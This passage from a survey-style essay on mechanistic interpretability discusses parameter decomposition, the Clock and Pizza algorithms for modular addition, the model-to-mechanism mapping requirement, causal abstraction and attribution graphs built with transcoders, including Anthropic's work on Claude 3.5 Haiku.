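The third property is the strictest. Leaving out the remainder, the experimenter replaces a weight matrix with

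W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

where each m_c can take any value from g_c to 1. If a piece has an importance of 1, it stays at full strength, and if it has an importance of 0, the experimenter can remove it, keep it or turn it down. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice. Nobody can try them all, so the method draws some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the worst.

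A test that only removed all the unimportant pieces together would be much weaker. Suppose that one piece raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. The stricter test also removes them one at a time, which shows that each matters.

The stricter test also stops researchers from imposing components by inventing a separate piece for every text, chosen to give the right output on that text, and declaring it the only important one. Those pieces would form a giant look-up table that reveals nothing about the network. They fail the test because they interfere with one another when the experimenter leaves the others switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same requirement prevents a method from splitting one mechanism into many near-copies and marking only one as important, because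 switching on the rest would make the output far too large.

### What the pieces do

The results support this argument. When the researchers varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original, the decomposition used almost the same number. They compared this with transcoders, which imitate an MLP block using a larger set of sparse features. Of the features in a transcoder with about 4,000, 57% had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Between the smallest and largest decomposition runs, 2.7% of the weight pieces had more than one match. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because pieces from different runs resembled each other less than transcoder features did, so double matches were less likely.

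Many pieces had recognizable roles, which often spanned more than one attention head. In the second layer, the decomposition found a query piece and a key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, that together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others changed it very little. A conventional analysis would have called one head in this layer the previous-token head, because it gave most of its attention to the previous token. The heads seemed to carry different information forward, which may be why the model uses several of them to attend to recent tokens.

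The researchers also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that gave this answer with everything else removed, and found six. These formed two tidy pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb "lost". With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which other pieces to leave on.

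A set of 150 pieces withstood such choices better, but the worst case still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six pieces were enough to produce the word, but they left out whatever normally suppresses competing answers. This suggests another reason to doubt small circuits that researchers have tested only in isolation, since such a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out part of what the model does.

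Transcoders had a related weakness. With their usual training, they lost more accuracy than the weight pieces at a given sparsity. When trained on the model's final output instead, the best ones did better than the weight pieces, but only under the conditions they had trained for. Some transcoders that learned from the original model's activations raised its prediction error by as little as 0.18, but by about 3 when each received activations already altered by earlier transcoders. The weight pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

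### Editing by hand

If a piece is a component, a researcher should be able to change it and predict the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that mattered mainly at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its input vector v and replaced its output vector u with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

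The edit worked as intended, but the researchers acknowledge that it was a favourable case. They picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces for them and little else. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way of training a small adjustment to a model's weights. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but caused more disturbance elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures.

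Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a sharper test in a larger model with 12 layers. They decomposed only what the model needs for two lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and left the rest of each matrix whole. They then took one piece specific to each line and swapped the two pieces' output vectors. As they had predicted, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried only two pairs of pieces, and short memorized phrases are easy targets. But the method did not train the pieces to be interchangeable, so the successful swap is better evidence for components than a good reconstruction would be.

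### Limits of the decomposition

The decomposition of the four-layer model is far from complete. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The decomposition also has limited resistance to adversarial ablation, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. In a search for the worst combination to ablate, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

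It isn't clear how much resistance to ablation a decomposition should have. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit random interference between unused pieces, so requiring complete resistance might rule out decompositions that we would consider correct. They suggest requiring resistance only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. This is sensible for practical work, but it means that what counts as a component depends partly on what people plan to do with it.

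Runs with different random starts also produce different pieces. The researchers matched each piece from one run with its closest counterpart in another and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means identical directions.

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Output vectors (u) of weight pieces | 0.48 |
| Input vectors (v) of weight pieces | 0.52 |
| Whole weight pieces (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
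| Output vectors before training the decomposition | 0.13 |
| Transcoder features, usual training | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The weight pieces from different runs agree more than chance, but much less than expected if each run found the same objects. Transcoders with their usual training agree best, even though their features split. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to identify components, since a method can produce the same error in every run.

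Bushnaq and colleagues also assume, without being able to test it, that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, nobody could separate them. They say that pieces with all four properties would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this presupposes such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) raises the narrower worry that the weights alone don't determine which of a matrix's many possible decompositions the model uses. It proposes decomposing weights and activations together, so that researchers can describe each piece by the features it reads or writes.

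### Networks trained to come apart

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training a network to have separable parts. Filan and colleagues trained a small classifier with a penalty for poor clusterability, which made it more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters lowered accuracy and didn't produce modules with distinct roles, and that making modules compete for inputs worked better.

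In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the part it needed for a simple task, such as closing a string in Python with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuits were often small enough to explain connection by connection. Greater sparsity made the models less capable, though the trade-off was milder in larger models. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

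These sparse models show that a transformer can do some language tasks with a few legible parts, but not that ordinary transformers do them that way. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using a thousand connections where ten would do, and a network trained to use few connections may learn a different solution. Sparse models are useful as a control, since a method that fails to find components in them would be hard to trust on an ordinary model.

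### One correct decomposition or several

Many interpretability researchers write as if a network had one true set of parts. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, treats feature splitting as a pathology and aims for an atomic and unique set of features. Williams and colleagues argue that this assumption needs a defence. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the single correct one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Different purposes may call for different decompositions, a position known as explanatory pluralism, so splitting doesn't have to be a problem. Researchers can use the broad feature to detect base64 and the three narrow ones to study how the model predicts the next character.

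Pluralism about purposes fits this case well, but the comparison with levels in biology fits less well. An ion channel is part of a neuron, whereas base64 digits are a kind of base64 text. Splitting a feature gives finer categories, which aren't necessarily parts of a lower-level mechanism.

A pluralist can still reject some directions. If an autoencoder has a direction for blue squares only because its penalty favours combinations, and later weights respond to blue and square separately, the direction misdescribes the network. Similarly, the six pieces that produce "her" can summarise two important pathways, but predictions of ablation effects based on them would be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues can accept these criticisms because their own standard includes intervention.

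The search for a single set of parts has also had some successes. In a toy model built to process 100 input features, parameter decomposition found 100 pieces, one for each feature. A pluralist can accept this result, and the finding that some features persist across autoencoders of every size, but has no particular reason to expect either. The return of lost broad features is even harder to explain unless the model's representations have some structure of their own.

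Neither position easily explains why two runs of the same parameter decomposition disagree. The runs had the same purpose, so a difference in purposes can't be the reason. If there is one correct set of pieces, at least one run missed much of it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions, because networks can implement the same behaviour in many ways. The method may also be imperfect, and nobody has yet distinguished between the two possibilities.

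Vigouroux and Sharkey's results suggest that the answer may depend on how much of the network one tries to divide. For the two Python lines, two runs on the same four-layer model agreed closely, especially on the input vectors. Decomposing the two lines together gave 77 pieces, 69 of which had a strong match in separate decompositions of the individual lines. A narrow behaviour may therefore have a fairly definite set of parts even if the whole network doesn't. But the method may recover only some of a network's redundant mechanisms for a task, so two runs could agree and both be incomplete.

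## What must correspond between an explanation and the network

Even if every search finds the same parts, a researcher still has to say what those parts do together to explain a behaviour. That account can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the network produces them. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, to rule out accounts that are wrong in this way. By "model" they mean a scientist's description of a system, such as a set of equations, so here the trained network is the system being described.

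Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote the requirement, which has two parts:

1. The model's variables correspond to components, activities and organizational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon.
2. The dependencies that the model states among its variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

The invented echo head from earlier responds to repetition but has no effect on the output. Suppose someone explains copying with a model in which this head's activity raises B's logit. The model's variable for the head corresponds to a component of the network, but the model fails the second part of the requirement because changing the head's activity doesn't change the logit.

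### Models that only reproduce behaviour

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) discusses what mechanists call phenomenal models, which describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modulates them, but not its internal causal structure. For example, a network might add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 20 + 53 gives 14. A table of all 3,481 pairs and their sums would predict the network's answers perfectly, but it would be a phenomenal model because it doesn't describe how the network computes them.

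A phenomenal model can still explain some things. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain the popping, because it relates a gas's volume to its temperature. It doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, since it is only a more precise statement of that fact. Similarly, the table of sums explains why the network answered 14 and not 15 (the second number was 53, not 54), but not how the network adds.

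Craver's practical reason for wanting more is that a model of the mechanism answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing so after Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked. Similarly, someone who had only the table of sums would not know whether it still held if an engineer removed one of the network's attention heads.

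### Possible, plausible and actual mechanisms

Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not the system contains them. Such a model can describe the wrong mechanism. For example, people can multiply numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what scientists know about the system's parts and organization. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organization that actually produce the phenomenon.

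A program that solves a network's task is a how-possibly model of the network. The model becomes more plausible if the architecture could run the program and the activations contain its intermediate values. To show that it is a how-actually model, researchers have to intervene on the parts that supposedly hold those values and observe the effects the program predicts.

Interpretability researchers make a similar distinction when they speak of faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter than 3M in that it requires a match at every layer, but it is less strict about causes.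 An account that included the echo head could match the activations perfectly on ordinary text and still attribute to the head an effect it doesn't have.

### How much detail the mapping needs

Critics have read 3M as requiring a model to describe everything about a mechanism, so that adding detail always improves it. On that reading, the best explanation of a network would be a complete list of its weights. Siegel and Craver disagree, saying that 3M only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that reveal nothing. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that only relevant details matter, where relevance depends on the contrast one wants to explain. For a network, the contrast might be why it answers 14 and not 15.

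Craver also replies, more pragmatically, that an ideally complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. This reply excuses leaving out details for convenience even when they may be relevant, such as the small contributions of hundreds of neurons. The make of the chip, by contrast, is irrelevant to why the answer is 14. Researchers should say which kind of detail their explanation of a network omits, because only omitting relevant details can make its predictions wrong.

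These replies make 3M reasonable but easy to satisfy. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists haven't said which parts a good model should describe, or in how much detail. She imagines a model that divides a neuron into four large chunks. A neurotransmitter changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitter. The model is true and describes organized parts that affect one another, but biologists wouldn't accept it. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error. Describing the same neuron atom by atom would be a zooming error.

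Craver's tests for real parts don't exclude the quarter-neurons. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with several instruments and manipulate it to change other things. It exists in healthy cells, and its ability to pass on the signal is as stable as the neuron's behaviour. It also passes the mutual manipulability test. Mechanists often advise describing a system one level below the phenomenon, but this doesn't help until one knows which parts are the components. Franklin-Hall also rejects the suggestion that good parts are whichever ones scientists accept, because this only describes what scientists do.

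The same problem arises for networks. One could divide GPT-2 small's 12 layers into four blocks of three and say that each block affects the next. Changing the prompt changes every block's output, and patching any of these outputs changes the logits. This four-block model satisfies 3M but explains almost nothing about how the network predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

Craver's what-if questions give some reason to prefer attention heads to these blocks, since a model with heads predicts the results of more interventions. But a model that lists every multiplication would predict even more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a reason to prefer less detail. They connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation reproduces many observations from a short description. Together these standards favour models that predict a lot with few parts. They don't determine how much accuracy to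 give up for a shorter description, so Franklin-Hall's complaint still partly applies.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, shows how two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed small transformers trained on this task and described an algorithm now known as the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then described a different algorithm for the same task.

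Both algorithms place each number on a circle. The network represents the number a as the vector (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the number of hours on the clock, and k is a whole number called the frequency. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, consecutive hours are 30 degrees apart.

The Clock adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

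sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza averages the two vectors, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Later steps double the angle, and the logit for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the strength of the signal, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The table shows four pairs that add up to 8 on a 12-hour clock.

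| Pair | Difference | Clock's logit for 8 | Pizza's logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm gets the first three right, with decreasing confidence. It cannot determine the sum of 1 and 7 because they are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is 10 rather than 8.

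A network can avoid this failure by using several frequencies. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, trained on a 59-hour clock, used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the formula gives strengths of about 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the second and third frequencies make up for the first. This network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle of its input vectors, and 91.4% when they kept three.

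This network had constant attention, meaning it gave both numbers equal weight. The researchers compared it with a transformer that had ordinary, learned attention. They expected the two networks to differ because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza only needs absolute values. ReLU neurons can compute these easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as expected in a Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with learned attention. The researchers also compared the effects of slightly changing each of the two input vectors. These effects should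 match in a Pizza, because it averages the inputs and so treats them alike. Their similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with learned attention.

When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who had thought only of the Clock might have considered 75% a fairly good fit, so a partial match with the logits is weak evidence that the network uses a given algorithm.

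### Does any trained network use the Clock?

Later work casts doubt on the Clock even for the network that was supposed to use it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at neurons in the first MLP layer. Before the nonlinear function, the input to such a neuron is roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed angles called phases. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

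(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The neuron then depends on a and b only through the sum of their two vectors, which is twice the Pizza's average.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one example of each kind of network from Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among neurons of a given frequency, and the points formed a disc, as expected for the Pizza. In the supposed Clock network, too, the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases had nearly the same distribution whether attention was constant or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

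The paper's appendices suggest a milder conclusion, that networks with learned attention probably work mostly like the Pizza, with a little of the Clock's multiplication. On the test that nudges each input vector, the two kinds of network still differed strongly as groups, though some individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also had a term that depends on a + b, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. If these networks do work mostly like the Pizza, the Clock was partly a how-possibly model that researchers took for a how-actually one.

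Multiplication may matter more in other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a model that does modular addition with images. Product terms such as cos(wa) sin(wb), which the Clock algorithm uses, dominated the input to the nonlinear function in one of the model's feedforward blocks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) unifies the two algorithms in a different way, by describing them more abstractly. The description starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. The researchers argue that networks do something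 similar, but approximately. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that are neighbours at its frequency, and combining several frequencies singles out one answer. They found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison is fair if the question is why networks need only a few frequencies. It is less helpful if the question is why a network is more confident about 4 + 4 than about 2 + 6, because the answer depends on whether the network averages. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, the difference between the two algorithms is relevant to the second question but perhaps not to the first.

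The choice of variables can also determine whether a network looks intelligible. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply on a clock had seemed to use nearly every frequency, and therefore a messier algorithm than the one for addition, because researchers had described them in terms suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if one replaces each number with its discrete logarithm. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With numbers arranged by these logarithms, a transformer trained to multiply on a 113-hour clock used only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups. Researchers who fail to find a mapping may therefore have chosen the wrong variables.

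### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns the mapping requirement into a test a computer can run. Geiger and colleagues set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction*, first released in 2023, partly to keep interpretability researchers from "just-so" stories about networks. Millière and Buckner place ablation and similar interventions within the same framework.

The researcher first writes down an algorithm with a small number of variables, then aligns each variable with a part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a set of directions in activation space. This corresponds to the first half of 3M. To test the second half, the researcher patches the part's activation on one input, x′, into the run on another, x. The same swap in the algorithm replaces the variable's value. If N is the network's output and A the algorithm's, the two should agree for every pair of inputs:

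N(x, part ← x′) = A(x, variable ← x′)

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. Let x be (2, 3, 4) and x′ be (5, 1, 8). The first two numbers add up to 5 in x and 6 in x′, so replacing the 5 with the 6 while processing x makes the algorithm output 6 + 4 = 10. If the part of the network thought to hold this sum really holds the sum of the last two numbers, the same swap brings in 1 + 8 = 9, and the network outputs 2 + 9 = 11. The different outputs show that the network adds the last two numbers first, although both algorithms give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

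The result also depends on which outputs the researcher compares. Suppose a single-frequency network averages its inputs, but a researcher thinks it is a Clock. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 have the same sum, so if the network were a Clock, swapping the intermediate value between them would change nothing. In fact, moving the average from 2 and 6 into the run on 4 and 4 halves every logit, though 8 still has the highest one. The researcher would therefore detect the error by comparing logits but not by checking only the top answer. Even agreement on every swap doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that two algorithms passed such tests on one small network.

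Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the function translating activations into an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. For example, if a layer's activations are different for every pair of input numbers, a complex enough function can recover both numbers and calculate whatever the algorithm requires. The researcher will then credit the network with a calculation that the function performed. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which leaves much less room for this error. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and the restriction is justified only if networks represent features linearly. Without some assumption of this kind, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the function's accuracy against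 its complexity. A successful mapping is therefore evidence about the network only if the researcher limits the function in advance, for reasons that don't depend on the algorithm being tested.

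## Explanations taken from replacement models

Causal abstraction requires a researcher to propose an algorithm before testing it, but nobody has one to propose for most of what a large language model does. Another approach is to train a more interpretable network to imitate parts of the model, and to take the explanation from that network. Anthropic drew wide attention to this approach with two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

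### Building a stand-in for the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder can show what an activation vector contains, but not what an MLP block does with it. A transcoder also uses features that are mostly inactive, but it learns to predict the block's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied the method to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the transcoder's features replace the block's neurons, a researcher can trace how one feature affects another without having to work through the block's own nonlinear function.

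Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If hˡ is the stream that enters the MLP block in layer l, the features at that layer have the activations

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_eˡ hˡ)

where JumpReLU replaces every number below a threshold with zero. The predicted output of the block is

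ŷˡ = Σₖ W_d^(k→l) aᵏ

where k runs over all layers up to and including l. Training penalizes both prediction errors and active features.

Features that write to many layers shorten the resulting paths, because models often strengthen the same information over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1.

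A full replacement model replaces every MLP block with the transcoder's predictions and runs the attention heads as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

To study a particular answer, they needed a model closer to the original, so they built a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors that the original computed on that prompt, and at every layer and position it adds an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. It reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, but this match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it however bad the transcoder is.

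### The attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model gets from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. With attention and normalization fixed, each feature affects the input of later features linearly, so the edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

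Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature, and the weight w(s→t) is a sum over all the paths between the two features through the residual stream and the attention heads.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives an input of 3 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 1.5), 1 from a feature for saying a capital, and 0.5 from an error node. The "Texas" feature then supplies two-thirds of the total input of 4.5. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past them.

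Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues produced, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin", as does a shortcut from "Dallas" that bypasses the "Texas" features.

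They tested this in Haiku itself by forcing groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

They also made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activation.

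Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and elsewhere later reviewed attempts to repeat such work. They report that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also activates "Texas" features before features for saying "Austin", though it also uses shortcuts that bypass this step. The intermediate step is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of one transcoder, but both studies relied on the same kind of method.

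### How well the predictions hold

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

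They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the true effect. Rescaling the replacement model's effects could have reduced that ratio only to about 0.36, so most of the error was in their direction. Over more layers, the errors grew substantially, and the sizes of the effects became badly wrong too. A prediction about a feature's effect one layer later is therefore much more credible than one about its effect ten layers later.

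Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Suppose an output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and that feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the completeness score is (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 1.9, or about 0.71.

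On one prompt from a patent document, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Later improvements have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a way to distribute active features among layers that raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with giving each layer a fixed number.

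### Putting attention back

Fixing the attention patterns can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The 2025 graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why any head attended to that token, so it leaves out the matching step of the induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

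Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (vₘᵀ W_QᵀW_K vₙ) + other terms

Here aₘ is the activation of feature m at the position the head attends from, bₙ is the activation of feature n at the position it attends to, and vₘ and vₙ are the features' directions. The other terms come from biases and from whatever the features don't capture.

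A researcher also needs to know which heads are responsible for each edge, which is hard when the two features are several layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can cross each layer in 13 ways, through any of the heads or by staying in the residual stream. Over five layers, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, effects through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and researchers may learn little about other prompts from an edge.

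For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle signal from the earlier "Sally", but only where those heads used it to determine where to attend, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required intervening on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, so other heads had apparently been compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

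Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input that determines where these heads attend changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this.

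Other researchers have replaced the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a sparse substitute called Lorsa. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. Neuronpedia now offers a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes. These graphs cover more of the computation but depend more on substitutes, so there is more to check against the original model.

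Researchers can avoid substitutes for attention by working with the original model's queries and keys, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does. They can also retrain the model to exchange information between fewer positions, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Researchers then needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the influence between features. But the resulting graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the ordinary one.

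### Which parts of the graph correspond to the original

Under Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, the graph's nodes should correspond to parts of the original model and its edges to causal relations. Token and output nodes meet this requirement easily, because the original has the same token vectors and logits. Feature nodes are harder to judge. Because the error terms keep the activations exact, a "Texas" feature responds to a pattern that occurs in Haiku's residual stream. But the feature also writes a set of vectors to later layers, and the original may have nothing that produces those vectors together or in response to that pattern.

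*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and builds attribution graphs directly from the original model's neurons. Keeping all the neurons gives a replacement score of 1, because no errors remain. With only 10 to 100 active units per token, one widely used set of transcoders scored higher than neurons did, but another type did not. A researcher may therefore have to choose between using parts that certainly exist in the original model and having a graph small enough to read.

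The edges run through the original model's own attention heads and residual connections, and use its attention weights on that prompt. But each edge connects a vector that the transcoder writes to a pattern that the transcoder reads. If either is wrong, the edge can follow a real route without describing anything that the original model sends along it.

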